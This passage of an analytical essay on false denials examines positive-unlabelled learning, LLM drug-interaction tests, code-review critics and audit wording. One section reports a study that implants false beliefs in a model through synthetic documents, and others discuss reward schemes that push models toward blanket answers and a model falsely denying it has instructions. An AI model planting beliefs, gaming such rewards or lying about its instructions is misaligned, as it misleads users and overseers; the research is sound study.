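Elkan and Noto worked out how to correct for this in a simple case. Suppose that a database lists a share *c* of all real cases, and that every real case has the same chance of being listed. A model trained to tell listed examples from unlisted ones learns the probability that an example is listed. Only real cases are listed, so:

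P(listed) = P(real) × *c*, and therefore P(real) = P(listed) / *c*

If 60 of 100 similar drug pairs interact and a database lists half of all interactions (*c* = 0.5), the database will list about 30 of the pairs, and a well-trained model will predict 0.3 for each pair. Someone who mistakes this for the chance of an interaction, and answers "no" to anything below 50%, will deny that the drugs interact. Dividing 0.3 by *c* gives the true chance, 0.6, which changes the answer to "yes".

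In the terms used earlier, *c* is the sensitivity of the people who compiled the database. It is also the highest prediction a well-trained model can give. If a database lists only 40% of interactions, even the most obvious interaction gets a prediction of 0.4. A system that answers "yes" only to predictions above 0.5 would then answer "no" to every pair without being designed to.

The chance is lower if one already knows that the database does not list the pair. Of the 70 unlisted pairs in the example, 30 interact, or 43%. Writing *g* for the model's prediction, the general formula is:

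P(real, given unlisted) = [(1 − *c*) / *c*] × [*g* / (1 − *g*)]

Elkan and Noto use this figure to train a second, better model. Each unlabelled example enters the training data twice, in this case as a positive with weight 0.43 and as a negative with weight 0.57. The model learns from the missing entry without treating it as proof that the example is negative.

They could also check how many real cases a database leaves out. They drew 4,906 records at random from a general protein database, excluding those already in TCDB. An earlier manual search had identified 348 of these records as proteins that belonged in TCDB, so treating all 4,906 as negatives would have mislabelled about 7% of them.

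The correction requires knowing *c*, which is hard to determine. Elkan and Noto estimate it from the model's average prediction for known real cases, but this is exact only if real cases never look like other cases. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that the data alone cannot determine *c*, because few labels may mean that real cases are rare or that people have labelled few of them.

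Some real interactions are also more likely to be listed than others, because doctors are more likely to notice an interaction between two common drugs than one between two rare ones. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses this harder problem, in which the labelled examples are a biased sample of the real ones. With such a sample, dividing by a single average *c* would exaggerate the chance of an interaction between well-studied drugs and understate it for little-studied ones. The remaining false denials would be concentrated among the little-studied drugs, where a patient is also least likely to find the right answer elsewhere.

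### Training on unlisted drug pairs

De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis (2025), in *LLMs for Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction*, trained language models to answer "interaction" or "no interaction" when given the names of two drugs, their chemical structures, and the genes and organisms they act on. The positive examples came from DrugBank, a large drug database, and 13 other collections of interactions. The negative examples were pairs that none of these sources listed, so nobody had shown that they were safe.

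Pooling the sources was a sensible precaution. After removing duplicates, De Vito and colleagues had 21,947 interactions that were in the other collections but missing from their DrugBank data, even though that data included both drugs in each pair. If they had used DrugBank alone, some of these pairs could have been included among the negatives. The pooled sources are presumably incomplete too, but they do not estimate how many interactions are missing.

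They fine-tuned five models on just 1,000 pairs, half of them listed and half unlisted, and tested them on 1,090 others with the same split. They report sensitivity and accuracy but not specificity. When the two halves are equal, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so:

Specificity = 2 × accuracy − sensitivity

The table uses this formula to show how both rates changed for four of the models.

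| | Listed pairs called interactions, before → after | Unlisted pairs called safe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% → 93% | 72% → 92% |
| Phi-3.5 | 84% → 96% | 23% → 87% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% → 97% | 3% → 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35% → 72% | 92% → 94% |

Before training, Qwen2.5 3B reported an interaction for almost every pair, while Gemma 2 9B missed about two-thirds of the listed interactions. Training on the same 1,000 examples reduced each model's main error. The even split between yes and no probably helped, since a model could not do well by always giving the same answer, but De Vito and colleagues did not train any model on an uneven set for comparison.

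An even split between yes and no answers is less suitable for testing. DrugBank lists 1.4 million interactions among 16,581 drugs, about 1% of the possible pairs. Many of those drugs are experimental, so the share is probably higher among drugs that patients take together, but nothing suggests that it is half.

Phi-3.5 had a sensitivity of 97.8% and an accuracy of 91.9%, according to the paper's abstract. Its calculated specificity on the larger outside collections is about 85%. In a balanced test, where half the pairs interact, about 87% of its warnings and 97% of its denials would be right. If only 50 of 1,000 pairs interacted, it would find 49 of them but also give about 143 false warnings. Only about one warning in four would then be right, while 99.9% of its denials would be. The balanced test therefore makes the model's warnings look much more reliable than they would be in ordinary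 use, and makes its denials look slightly less reliable.

These calculations assume that the unlisted pairs are harmless. If 7% of them interacted, the same share as in the protein records, up to about half of Phi-3.5's apparent false warnings could be correct. If Phi-3.5 missed those interactions instead, the test would have counted its false denials as correct. We can't tell from the scores alone which happened, or how often.

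### Documents that say they are false

Ordinary text, unlike a list of interactions, contains denials. Fact-checkers repeat false claims to reject them, and encyclopedias describe myths. What a model learns from such text depends on whether the denial affects what it learns from the rest of the document.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how to give models false beliefs. For each false claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and academic papers. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. The claims ranged from plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022) to egregious (gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square). The training often worked. For example, a model trained to think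 that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F also used that temperature in tasks that did not mention the claim.

The researchers then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every document. The short version said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The long version also identified the false parts. Both weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. A warning that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" worked no better.

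The model could understand these warnings. When the researchers asked it whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised them as false. The researchers conclude that the model either does not use this ability during training or learns the claim anyway.

One method did prevent the false beliefs. The researchers trained the model on conversations whose instructions described the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the claim. Putting the same request at the top of ordinary documents was less effective. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the conversations changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers, but this is a guess.

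A model that ignores a warning will probably affirm the false claim. For example, it could learn that a drug causes some illness from a page that begins by calling this a myth. But the experiment does not closely resemble real fact-checking. The warnings were attached to documents that otherwise supported the claim, whereas a fact-checker argues against it throughout. Few claims also appear in 40,000 documents written to support them. The results show that labelling a claim as false is a weak way to teach a model to deny it, but they do not show that models fail to learn from a proper refutation.

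The same study offers some evidence on false denials of recent events. The researchers chose surprising events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false documents in which they had not happened. Before training on these documents, the model declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions on the events, saying that they were after its cutoff. When it did answer, it often agreed with the false version, which the researchers attribute to the real events seeming less plausible. After training on the documents, which taught it to deny the events, it declined only about 20% of the time.

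### Rewards for finding something and for finding nothing

In reinforcement learning, a developer can automate the reward for reporting a crash, because a second program can run the input the model supplies and check whether the crash occurs. Security tests that require a working exploit work the same way. A "no flaw" answer gives the second program nothing to run, so the developer can reliably reward that answer only for code already known to be sound.

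Such programs are hard to obtain in large numbers. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of how to train models to judge code, notes that self-contained, runnable code with test cases is scarce even in curated collections of programming-contest problems. Researchers have tried to generate tests automatically, but these tests often cover too few of the ways code can fail. If the tests miss a bug, a model loses a point for reporting it and gains one for denying it.

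The mix of sound and flawed programs also matters. Suppose a model gets one point for a correct verdict and none for a wrong one. The table shows the points per 100 programs for three strategies. The careful reviewer detects 80% of flawed programs and clears 90% of sound ones.

| | All programs flawed | Half flawed | 5% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports a flaw | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Always says there is none | 0 | 50 | 95 |
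| Careful reviewer | 80 | 85 | 89.5 |

If the training set contains no sound programs, the best of these strategies is to report a flaw every time. If only 5% of the programs are flawed, the best is to deny a flaw every time. Careful review is the best strategy only when half the programs are flawed.

A developer can fix the last column by changing the rewards. If finding a flaw earns 19 points, the careful reviewer gets 161.5 points and the other two get 95 each. Rewarding a correct "none" can't fix the first column, because no model would ever earn that reward. The developer would have to add sound programs or penalise each invented flaw separately.

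A model that recognised every flaw would score 100 in all three columns. The incentive to give the more common answer is strongest when a model cannot tell sound programs from flawed ones. That could explain negative bias if "no" was usually the right answer in training, but nobody has shown this for the models that Song and colleagues tested. Letting a model abstain would weaken the incentive only if abstaining scored higher than a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues found that most benchmarks do not score it that way.

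### CriticGPT and the trade between missed and invented bugs

OpenAI measured both errors in an early attempt to train a model to find mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote reviews of short pieces of code. Paid programmers added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They rated several reviews of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to build the reward for training CriticGPT.

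A planted bug gives raters something definite to look for. Code without planted bugs was less useful, partly because nobody had confirmed that it was correct. Raters agreed less often about which reviews of this code were better, and critics trained only on it did much worse. The researchers suspect that the disagreement made the reward less reliable.

McAleese and colleagues say that the large majority of CriticGPT's training data contained planted bugs, although their published token counts imply about 56%. The reasoning behind the payoff table suggests that training on so few sound programs might teach a model to report too many bugs. But CriticGPT was more cautious than ChatGPT in a test on bugs that people had previously caught in ChatGPT's answers. More of its claims were right, but its reviews could be less complete. It missed fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did.

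The raters' instructions, which were to favour accurate, concise reviews without trivial complaints, may explain the difference. A review that invented a bug could therefore lose marks even if the code contained a real one. The payoff table has no separate penalty for invented flaws. Greater skill also played a part, because CriticGPT made fewer errors of both kinds than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

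The researchers could also adjust the balance after training. They generated 28 reviews of each piece of code, added a bonus for every comment to each review's predicted rating, and chose the review with the highest total. A larger bonus produced longer reviews, which caught more real bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training other models. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and invented fewer.

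Tests of CriticGPT also showed that human approval is an unreliable sign that an answer is sound. Researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again, and 24% of the time those people found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without its help, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Even so, a developer who used every "flawless" answer as an example with no problems would have rewarded some false denials.

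### Code reviewers in daily use

OpenAI later built a reviewer into Codex, its coding agent. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read a whole project and run code (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). Giving a GPT-5 model these abilities helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. As with CriticGPT, a more capable reviewer can reduce both missed bugs and false alarms, while telling a given reviewer to be more or less selective reduces one but increases the other.

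Their formula for whether a comment is worth making weighs the harm it could prevent against the cost of checking it and the harm of a false alarm. Let *q* be the chance that the comment is right, *B* the benefit if it is, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the damage from a false alarm. The comment is worthwhile when:

*q* × *B* − *V* − (1 − *q*) × *F* > 0, which means *q* > (*V* + *F*) / (*B* + *F*)

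Suppose that checking a comment takes an hour and a false alarm wastes another hour. A bug that would take 20 hours to repair later is worth reporting if the chance that it is real exceeds about 10%. For a bug that would take three hours, the threshold is 50%. A reviewer that applied one threshold to all bugs would either miss serious ones or report too many minor ones.

Saying nothing always scores zero in this formula. The lost benefit *B* covers the damage from a bug the reviewer misses, but the formula has no separate term for the effect of a programmer seeing a clean review and skipping a check they would otherwise have made. Trębacz and colleagues do warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

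OpenAI chose to let the deployed reviewer miss somewhat more bugs so that more of its comments would be right, because programmers ignore or switch off a tool that raises too many false alarms. It makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses when training models to write code. Those checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for them to be over-sensitive. False alarms in training don't waste programmers' time, although too many could teach the coding model to write overly cautious code.

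In use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code. The paper does not report how many of the other 64% contain bugs. Its tests of how many bugs the reviewer finds use only bugs that people had already identified, so they cannot count any that everyone missed. The researchers acknowledge that these tests also cannot show whether the reviewer is right when it reports something new. Fewer accepted changes have later needed repairs, which is more encouraging, though the paper gives no figure.

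The scoring of another company's review tool has a similar gap. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) measures precision as the share of the tool's suggestions that programmers adopt, and recall as the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the tool. A review with no suggestions gets perfect precision, which is fair if the code is sound but not if it is faulty. Recall falls if a human reviewer spots a bug that the tool missed, but if both miss it, the tool's false denial affects neither score. A tool that never suggested anything would have perfect precision and zero recall, so a developer who chose between versions on precision alone would favour one that made no suggestions.

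### Declining to answer and denying

Companies also publish written rules for how their models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes those rules and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Such instructions can give a model a reason to make a false denial even when it knows the answer. If a developer tells a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential and a user asks about them, "I can't discuss that" is an abstention, while "I have no instructions" is a false denial.

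A model can keep its instructions secret by declining to discuss them or by falsely denying that it has any. A training reward that checked only for leaks would score both replies equally, so a developer who wants the model to decline without lying must also test for false denials. This test is easier to build than one for false denials of drug interactions or software flaws, because the developer wrote the instructions and knows they exist. But a rule against false denials would not stop a model from saying two drugs are safe together if it never learned that they interact.

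## Accuracy studies of drug-interaction checks

Researchers can measure how often a model overlooks drug interactions by giving it lists of medicines and comparing its answers with those of experts or an established database. Tayeb, Barausse and colleagues (2025) tested five models this way in *Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons*. DeepSeek-Chat missed 82% of the cases that called for action. ChatGPT-5 missed 2%, but it raised false alarms in 43% of the cases that called for no action.

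### Five models and three surgeons

The 500 cases were simulated patients having a wisdom tooth removed. Each took a painkiller, an antibiotic and a short course of steroids, as well as long-term medicines such as blood thinners or antidepressants. The models graded each case on a scale from the interaction database Lexicomp:

- A: no interaction
- B: no action needed
- C: monitor the patient
- D: consider changing the treatment
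- X: avoid the combination

Three oral surgeons graded the same cases independently and settled disagreements by majority vote. They could consult Lexicomp and two other reference works, and if these disagreed they chose the more serious grade. Tayeb and colleagues then counted D and X as requiring action. Their accuracy figures imply that 50 of the 500 cases did, which gives these results:

| | Cases requiring action found, of 50 | False alarms, of 450 | Accuracy on whether to act | Same grade as the surgeons |
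|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 9 | 0 | 91.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 44 | about 200 | about 58% | 45.6% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49 | 195 | 60.8% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | about 200 | about 60% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 261 | 47.8% | 33.8% |
| Always "no action" | 0 | 0 | 90% | |

DeepSeek-Chat agreed with the surgeons most often but also made by far the most false denials. Both were possible because nine in ten cases required no action. DeepSeek-Chat gave the same grade as the surgeons in 253 cases, and at most 9 of these could have required action. The surgeons gave few or no A grades, so the agreement score mostly measures how well a model distinguishes B from C. In judging whether action was needed, DeepSeek-Chat was barely more accurate than a system that never recommends action.

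ChatGPT-5 agreed less often because it graded slightly too severely. Only 9 of its 500 grades were more than one step away from the surgeons', so at least 186 of its 195 false alarms were cases that the surgeons wanted to monitor but ChatGPT-5 graded D. Many of DeepSeek-Chat's 41 misses were also small, since it graded at least 18 of them C, which still means monitoring the patient.

Such a C is a false denial if the target is an interaction that requires action, but not if the target is any interaction at all. The study also has too few As to show how often the models report an interaction between drugs that have none.

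The models differed less in knowledge than the table suggests. Given one case that required action and one that did not, ChatGPT-5 would give the more serious grade to the one requiring action 78% of the time and DeepSeek-Chat 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Much of the gap between 98% and 18% sensitivity must therefore come from how readily each model gives a D rather than a C. A surgeon who also treated DeepSeek-Chat's Cs as warnings would miss fewer serious cases but get more false alarms.

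How likely a "no action" is to be right also depends on how common serious interactions are. In the simulated cases the prevalence was 10%, but it can be much higher. Hecker, Frahm and colleagues (2022), in *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, checked the medicines of 627 patients in three databases, and at least one database listed a severe interaction for 35% of the patients. The table shows how often a "no action" would be right at each prevalence if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

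| | 10% require action | 35% require action |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no action" | 90% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 91.6% | 69% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 99.6% | 98% |

A "no action" answer from DeepSeek-Chat adds little to what the surgeon already knew, as expected from the empty-search formula when sensitivity is 18%. The same answer from ChatGPT-5 is much more informative. ChatGPT-5's warnings are less informative than its "no action" answers, since only one in five warnings was right at a prevalence of 10%. The paper reports a positive predictive value of 16 to 20% for all five models, but this cannot be true of DeepSeek-Chat, which raised no false alarms.

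The sensitivities are based on only 50 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed none of them, but by the rule of three its true miss rate could be as high as 6%. ChatGPT-5 missed one, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 11%.

### ChatGPT-5 in intensive care

Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave ChatGPT-5 real medication lists from 101 intensive-care patients at a Turkish hospital and asked it to report only D and X interactions. They compared its answers with those of the interaction checker in UpToDate, a reference service for doctors.

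Ceylan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4% for ChatGPT-5. These figures measure how well it distinguished grade D interactions from those graded X, the more severe grade, so they do not mean that it missed 30% of serious interactions. The researchers left out the 17 patients for whom UpToDate found nothing serious, and for the other 84 they treated D as the positive result and X as the negative one. If UpToDate's grade was D and ChatGPT-5's was X, they counted a false negative, although ChatGPT-5's warning was too strong.

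The paper also appears to swap sensitivity with positive predictive value, and specificity with negative predictive value, the mistake that Trevethan warns about. In its table, ChatGPT-5 gave a D to 44 of the 54 patients whom UpToDate graded D. That is a sensitivity of 81.5%, but the paper reports it as the positive predictive value.

Their count of individual alerts is more useful. ChatGPT-5 gave 726, which UpToDate graded as follows:

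| UpToDate's grade | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 349 | 48% |
| B, no action needed | 35 | 5% |
| C, monitor | 262 | 36% |
| D, consider changing the treatment | 59 | 8% |
| X, avoid | 21 | 3% |

Almost half the alerts were thus false affirmations by UpToDate's standard, and most of the rest exaggerated a real interaction. ChatGPT-5 also missed D interactions: it reported 59 and failed to report 25, or about 30% of the total. The paper does not give the number of missed X interactions. A doctor who asked for every serious interaction would probably read a missing entry as a denial.

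We can also estimate ChatGPT-5's specificity on single pairs of drugs. A patient taking *n* drugs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check. From the average and spread of the number of drugs per patient, we estimate about 33 pairs per patient, or 3,350 in all. ChatGPT-5 flagged 646 of the roughly 3,245 pairs that UpToDate did not grade D or X, so its specificity was about 80%. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, a patient with 33 pairs would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting no false alarms. ChatGPT-5 reported a serious interaction for all 17 patients for whom UpToDate had found none.

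When ChatGPT-5 did not flag a drug pair, it was right about 99% of the time. A system that never flagged anything would have been right about 97% of the time, because serious interactions are rare among all pairs.

The patient counts need some caution because the paper reports that UpToDate found a D or X interaction in 84 of the 101 patients, but also a median of zero interactions per patient, which would mean that at least half the patients had none. The alert counts are more consistent, since 726 alerts match the reported average of 7.2 per patient.

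Earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes warned too little rather than too much. Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, cite a study of hospital patients in which GPT-3.5 found only 6 to 16% of interactions, with a specificity above 95%. Ceylan and colleagues cite another in which ChatGPT found 80 interactions and conventional software found 280. A conference poster, *Can artificial intelligence assist in identifying drug interactions in critically ill patients*, reports that ChatGPT listed too many category C interactions and too few category D and X ones.

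But even GPT-3.5 did not always err toward missing interactions. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* (Ong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers 30 studies, describes one that compared four chatbots with the Micromedex database. Their accuracy ranged from 47 to 79%. All four had similar sensitivity, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had much lower specificity than the other two, meaning they raised more false alarms. The difference from the hospital study may lie partly in the task, since these chatbots judged one pair at a time, whereas the hospital study used patients' medication data. Chen and colleagues found that models are better at judging items than at listing them. That would explain why GPT-3.5 missed more interactions when it had to pick them out of a list, but not why ChatGPT-5 raised many false alarms on similar lists.

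### Tests in which "none" is never right

Some studies cannot measure false denials properly because they do not let the model deny an interaction, or because they include no case where a denial would be correct. Blotske and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and Llama 3 70B on 750 scenarios in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*. In 250 of these, the model had to name the interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. Every list contained exactly one such pair, and the required format did not allow the answer "none".

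The models named the wrong pair in 20 to 31% of cases. For X interactions, the paper's text gives a failure rate of 24 to 30%, the figure cited in the first section, but its results table implies 20 to 26%. In each failure, the model missed the real interaction and named another pair. It never said that the list was safe, and the test doesn't show how often it would have done so if allowed. The test does measure whether a model can pick out the most dangerous pair, regardless of how readily it warns. To measure false denials as well, Blotske and colleagues could have added lists without interactions and accepted "none" as an answer.

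In another 250 scenarios, the researchers asked the model which of two drugs interacts with a third, so "neither" was never right. The remaining 250 were single pairs, half with no known interaction. For each of these pairs, the researchers showed the model a proposed grade and asked whether it was correct. Half the proposed grades were right, and the rest were wrong grades chosen at random.

A model makes a false denial if it accepts "no known interaction" for a pair of drugs that does interact. Rejecting "grade X" for a pair whose real grade is C does not deny that the drugs interact. The published scores pool all the grades, so GPT-4o-mini's recall of 47% means that it accepted 47% of the correct grades, not that it found 47% of the interactions.

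Lee and colleagues asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, about 40 invented patients awaiting surgery, all with known drug interactions. They asked about each patient twice. ChatGPT gave a complete answer 76 times out of 80, which they report as a sensitivity of 95%. The other four answers each named at least one major interaction, so none of them described the drugs as safe together. But the test included no harmless combinations, so a system that warned about every combination would also have done well.

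Connecting a model to the medical literature might reduce both kinds of error. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compares ClinicalKey AI, an Elsevier assistant that searches the literature before answering, with LexiDrug, UpToDate's drug database. The two agreed on how the drugs interact in over 99% of 280 pairs. ClinicalKey AI recommended avoiding 174 of the pairs, while LexiDrug recommended avoiding 110. ClinicalKey AI rated the evidence as strong for 85% of the pairs, compared with 23.5% for LexiDrug.

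Literature search did not stop ClinicalKey AI from giving more severe warnings than the database. The study does not show whether ClinicalKey AI would deny a real interaction or invent one, because the researchers selected only important known interactions. Their prompt also began "Evaluate DDI between" (DDI means drug–drug interaction) and asked for the mechanism and severity, so a model would have had to reject the question's premise to say that there was no interaction.

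Tests of newer models are not necessarily more informative. *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* (Isleyen and Aydemir, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet on 36 pharmacology questions. Two surgeons rated the answers on five-point scales, which do not separate false denials from false affirmations. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition and compared their detection rates, which account for the problems a model misses but not those it wrongly reports.

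### "No known interaction" is also an absence claim

The lowest grade in LexiDrug means only that nobody has documented an interaction, and that claim is itself based on a search that found nothing. A study that uses a database as its reference standard treats the database's "no interaction" as a fact.

Blotske and colleagues write that conventional interaction software has "100% performance" in this area. But they took their test's correct answers from LexiDrug, so LexiDrug would score 100% on it even if it had missed many real interactions. Three pharmacists also reviewed the cases and may have caught some mistakes.

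Drug-interaction databases often disagree with each other. In *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) looked up six common antidepressants. For each one, the five checkers together listed between 1,084 and 1,206 interacting drugs, but no single checker listed more than 62% of them. All five listed only 12 to 20%. For example, a model that warned of an interaction between fluoxetine and the antibiotic levofloxacin would be right according to the two checkers that list it and wrong according to the three that don't. The comparison exaggerates the disagreement, though, because it leaves out the drugs that none of the five lists.

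Hecker and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of the 1,684 interactions that at least one of their three databases reported, only 19% appeared in all three. Coverage of herbal medicines is even less consistent. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, a study of patients in Vietnam, found that 104 of 120 herb–drug pairs appeared in only one of four databases.

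Severity ratings also differ between databases. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Micromedex rated 61% of the interactions as major, Drugs.com 22% and Lexicomp 16%. A study that counts only serious interactions could therefore find that a model missed many or very few, depending on which database the researchers chose.

The Medical Letter deliberately leaves out interactions that are useful in treatment, as well as those between general anaesthetics and drugs that patients are likely to receive during surgery. It may therefore show "No Interactions Found" for a pair that anaesthetists know to interact.

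Researchers can add further false certainty when they simplify the records. The Swiss database MediQ distinguishes drug pairs with no known interaction from pairs that its staff have not yet assessed. Hecker and colleagues merged the two "for simplicity". *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients* likewise combines "unknown" and "no known interaction" in one category, "none". This did little harm in studies that compared databases. If someone used such a category to test a model, however, pairs whose status is unknown would be treated as pairs that do not interact.

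*DART* (2025) describes an interaction checker that uses Italian regulatory documents. Its label "absent" covers both drug pairs with no known interaction and pairs whose interaction has no clinical importance. A patient who reads "absent" cannot tell which is meant, or whether anyone has studied the pair.

As with the unlisted pairs in De Vito and colleagues' data, some of ChatGPT-5's 349 apparent false affirmations in intensive care may have been real interactions that UpToDate does not list. Such gaps favour models that tend to deny interactions, because denying an unlisted interaction is scored as correct. Ceylan and colleagues acknowledge that a disagreement with UpToDate does not prove ChatGPT-5 wrong, and suggest using several databases or a panel of experts instead.

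Knowledge of interactions also changes. VUMC News reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used a language program to search 160,321 scientific articles. They found 111 interactions tied to severe reactions and verified them in the records of more than 3.4 million patients. A study that checked warnings against a database that did not yet list one of these interactions would have marked a correct warning as wrong.

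### Alert fatigue and missed harm

Alert fatigue is the usual objection to making a checker warn too much rather than too little, even if a missed interaction can kill and a false alarm wastes only a minute. Ray and Wilson (2026) define alert fatigue as the dismissal of alerts because there are too many or they are irrelevant. A doctor who has learned to click past warnings may also click past the one that matters, leaving the patient no safer than if the checker had falsely denied the interaction.

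In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined results from many studies and estimated that prescribers override 79.8% of interaction alerts from conventional software.

That rate could cancel out most of ChatGPT-5's advantage in the wisdom-tooth cases. If surgeons ignored 79.8% of its warnings at random, they would act on about 10 of the 49 correct ones. DeepSeek-Chat gave only 9 warnings, all correct, and surgeons who trusted it might act on every one. But doctors do not ignore warnings at random, and they may be more likely to heed an answer they asked for than a pop-up.

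Prescribers are also sometimes right to override an alert. At a hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Nearly half the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners.

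Older results from primary care are less reassuring. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode alerts most often and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so no single figure can show how much harm alert fatigue does.

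The benefit of the alerts is also unclear. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts had a modest effect on what doctors prescribed, but the reduction in harmful interactions was not statistically significant. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that the evidence suggests no major benefit for patients. Altman and Bland's warning applies, because the results are compatible with anything from 44% lower odds of harm to 34% higher odds.

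If surgeons did check every warning, ChatGPT-5 would find 40 more cases requiring action than DeepSeek-Chat, but it would also raise 195 more false alarms. It would then be the better choice if missing such a case is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. That seems likely for interactions that can cause serious bleeding, but less so for ones that make a drug slightly less effective. False alarms can harm patients as well as waste time. The ClinicalKey AI study warns that needless advice to avoid stomach-acid drugs could leave cancer patients with untreated symptoms or lead doctors to choose a less effective cancer treatment.

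Warning only about the most dangerous combinations can reduce false alarms. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* describes a randomised trial of this approach in nine intensive-care units, where staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations. An alert system can leave out minor interactions without denying that they exist, but a chatbot asked about two drugs has to answer. If the only known interaction is minor, "nothing that requires a change of treatment" is a much safer answer than "no interaction".

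## Security audits and the claim that code is safe

Accountants who look for errors and find none word their conclusions according to how thoroughly they looked. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard from the IAASB, sets out two kinds of conclusion for checks on anything other than past financial results. After thorough work ("reasonable assurance"), an accountant may state that the information is sound. After less work ("limited assurance"), the accountant may state only that, given the work performed, "no matter(s) has come to the attention" of the accountant to suggest otherwise.

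A limited-assurance report must also summarise the work and warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a fuller check would give. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw, so the standard also allows for abstention. It defines "engagement risk" as the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion when the information contains a serious error. This definition covers false denials but not false alarms.

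Security audits of code are often consulting work, which the standard does not cover, but careful auditors report in much the same way. They state which version of the code they examined, which parts they left out, what methods they used and how many days they spent. Qwen3 32B included none of these details when it wrote "No exploitation vector exists" about the faulty OpenBSD code. An accountant might have written "We read this one function, without running it, and noticed no way to exploit it." That would still have missed the flaw, but readers would have known how little work had been done.

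Such wording describes a search without measuring it, and the IAASB notes that accountants cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance. But judging how strongly an empty search supports a claim of safety requires knowing the search's sensitivity, which is the share of existing bugs it would find. Software engineers can estimate this by planting bugs and counting how many are found, or by comparing the bugs that two reviewers find independently.

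### Estimating how many flaws remain

In seeding, a developer plants known bugs in the code and counts how many of them a reviewer finds. Suppose that the reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted bugs, along with 12 real ones. The reviewer's sensitivity to planted bugs is then 75%. If it is the same for real bugs, the 12 are 75% of a total of 16:

Estimated real bugs = real bugs found × planted bugs / planted bugs found = 12 × 20 / 15 = 16

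By this estimate, four real bugs would remain. The estimate is too low if planted bugs are easier to find than real ones, which is likely, because people plant the kinds of mistakes they already know about. Even a reviewer who finds all 20 planted bugs could be missing up to about 15% of bugs of the same kind, by the rule of three.

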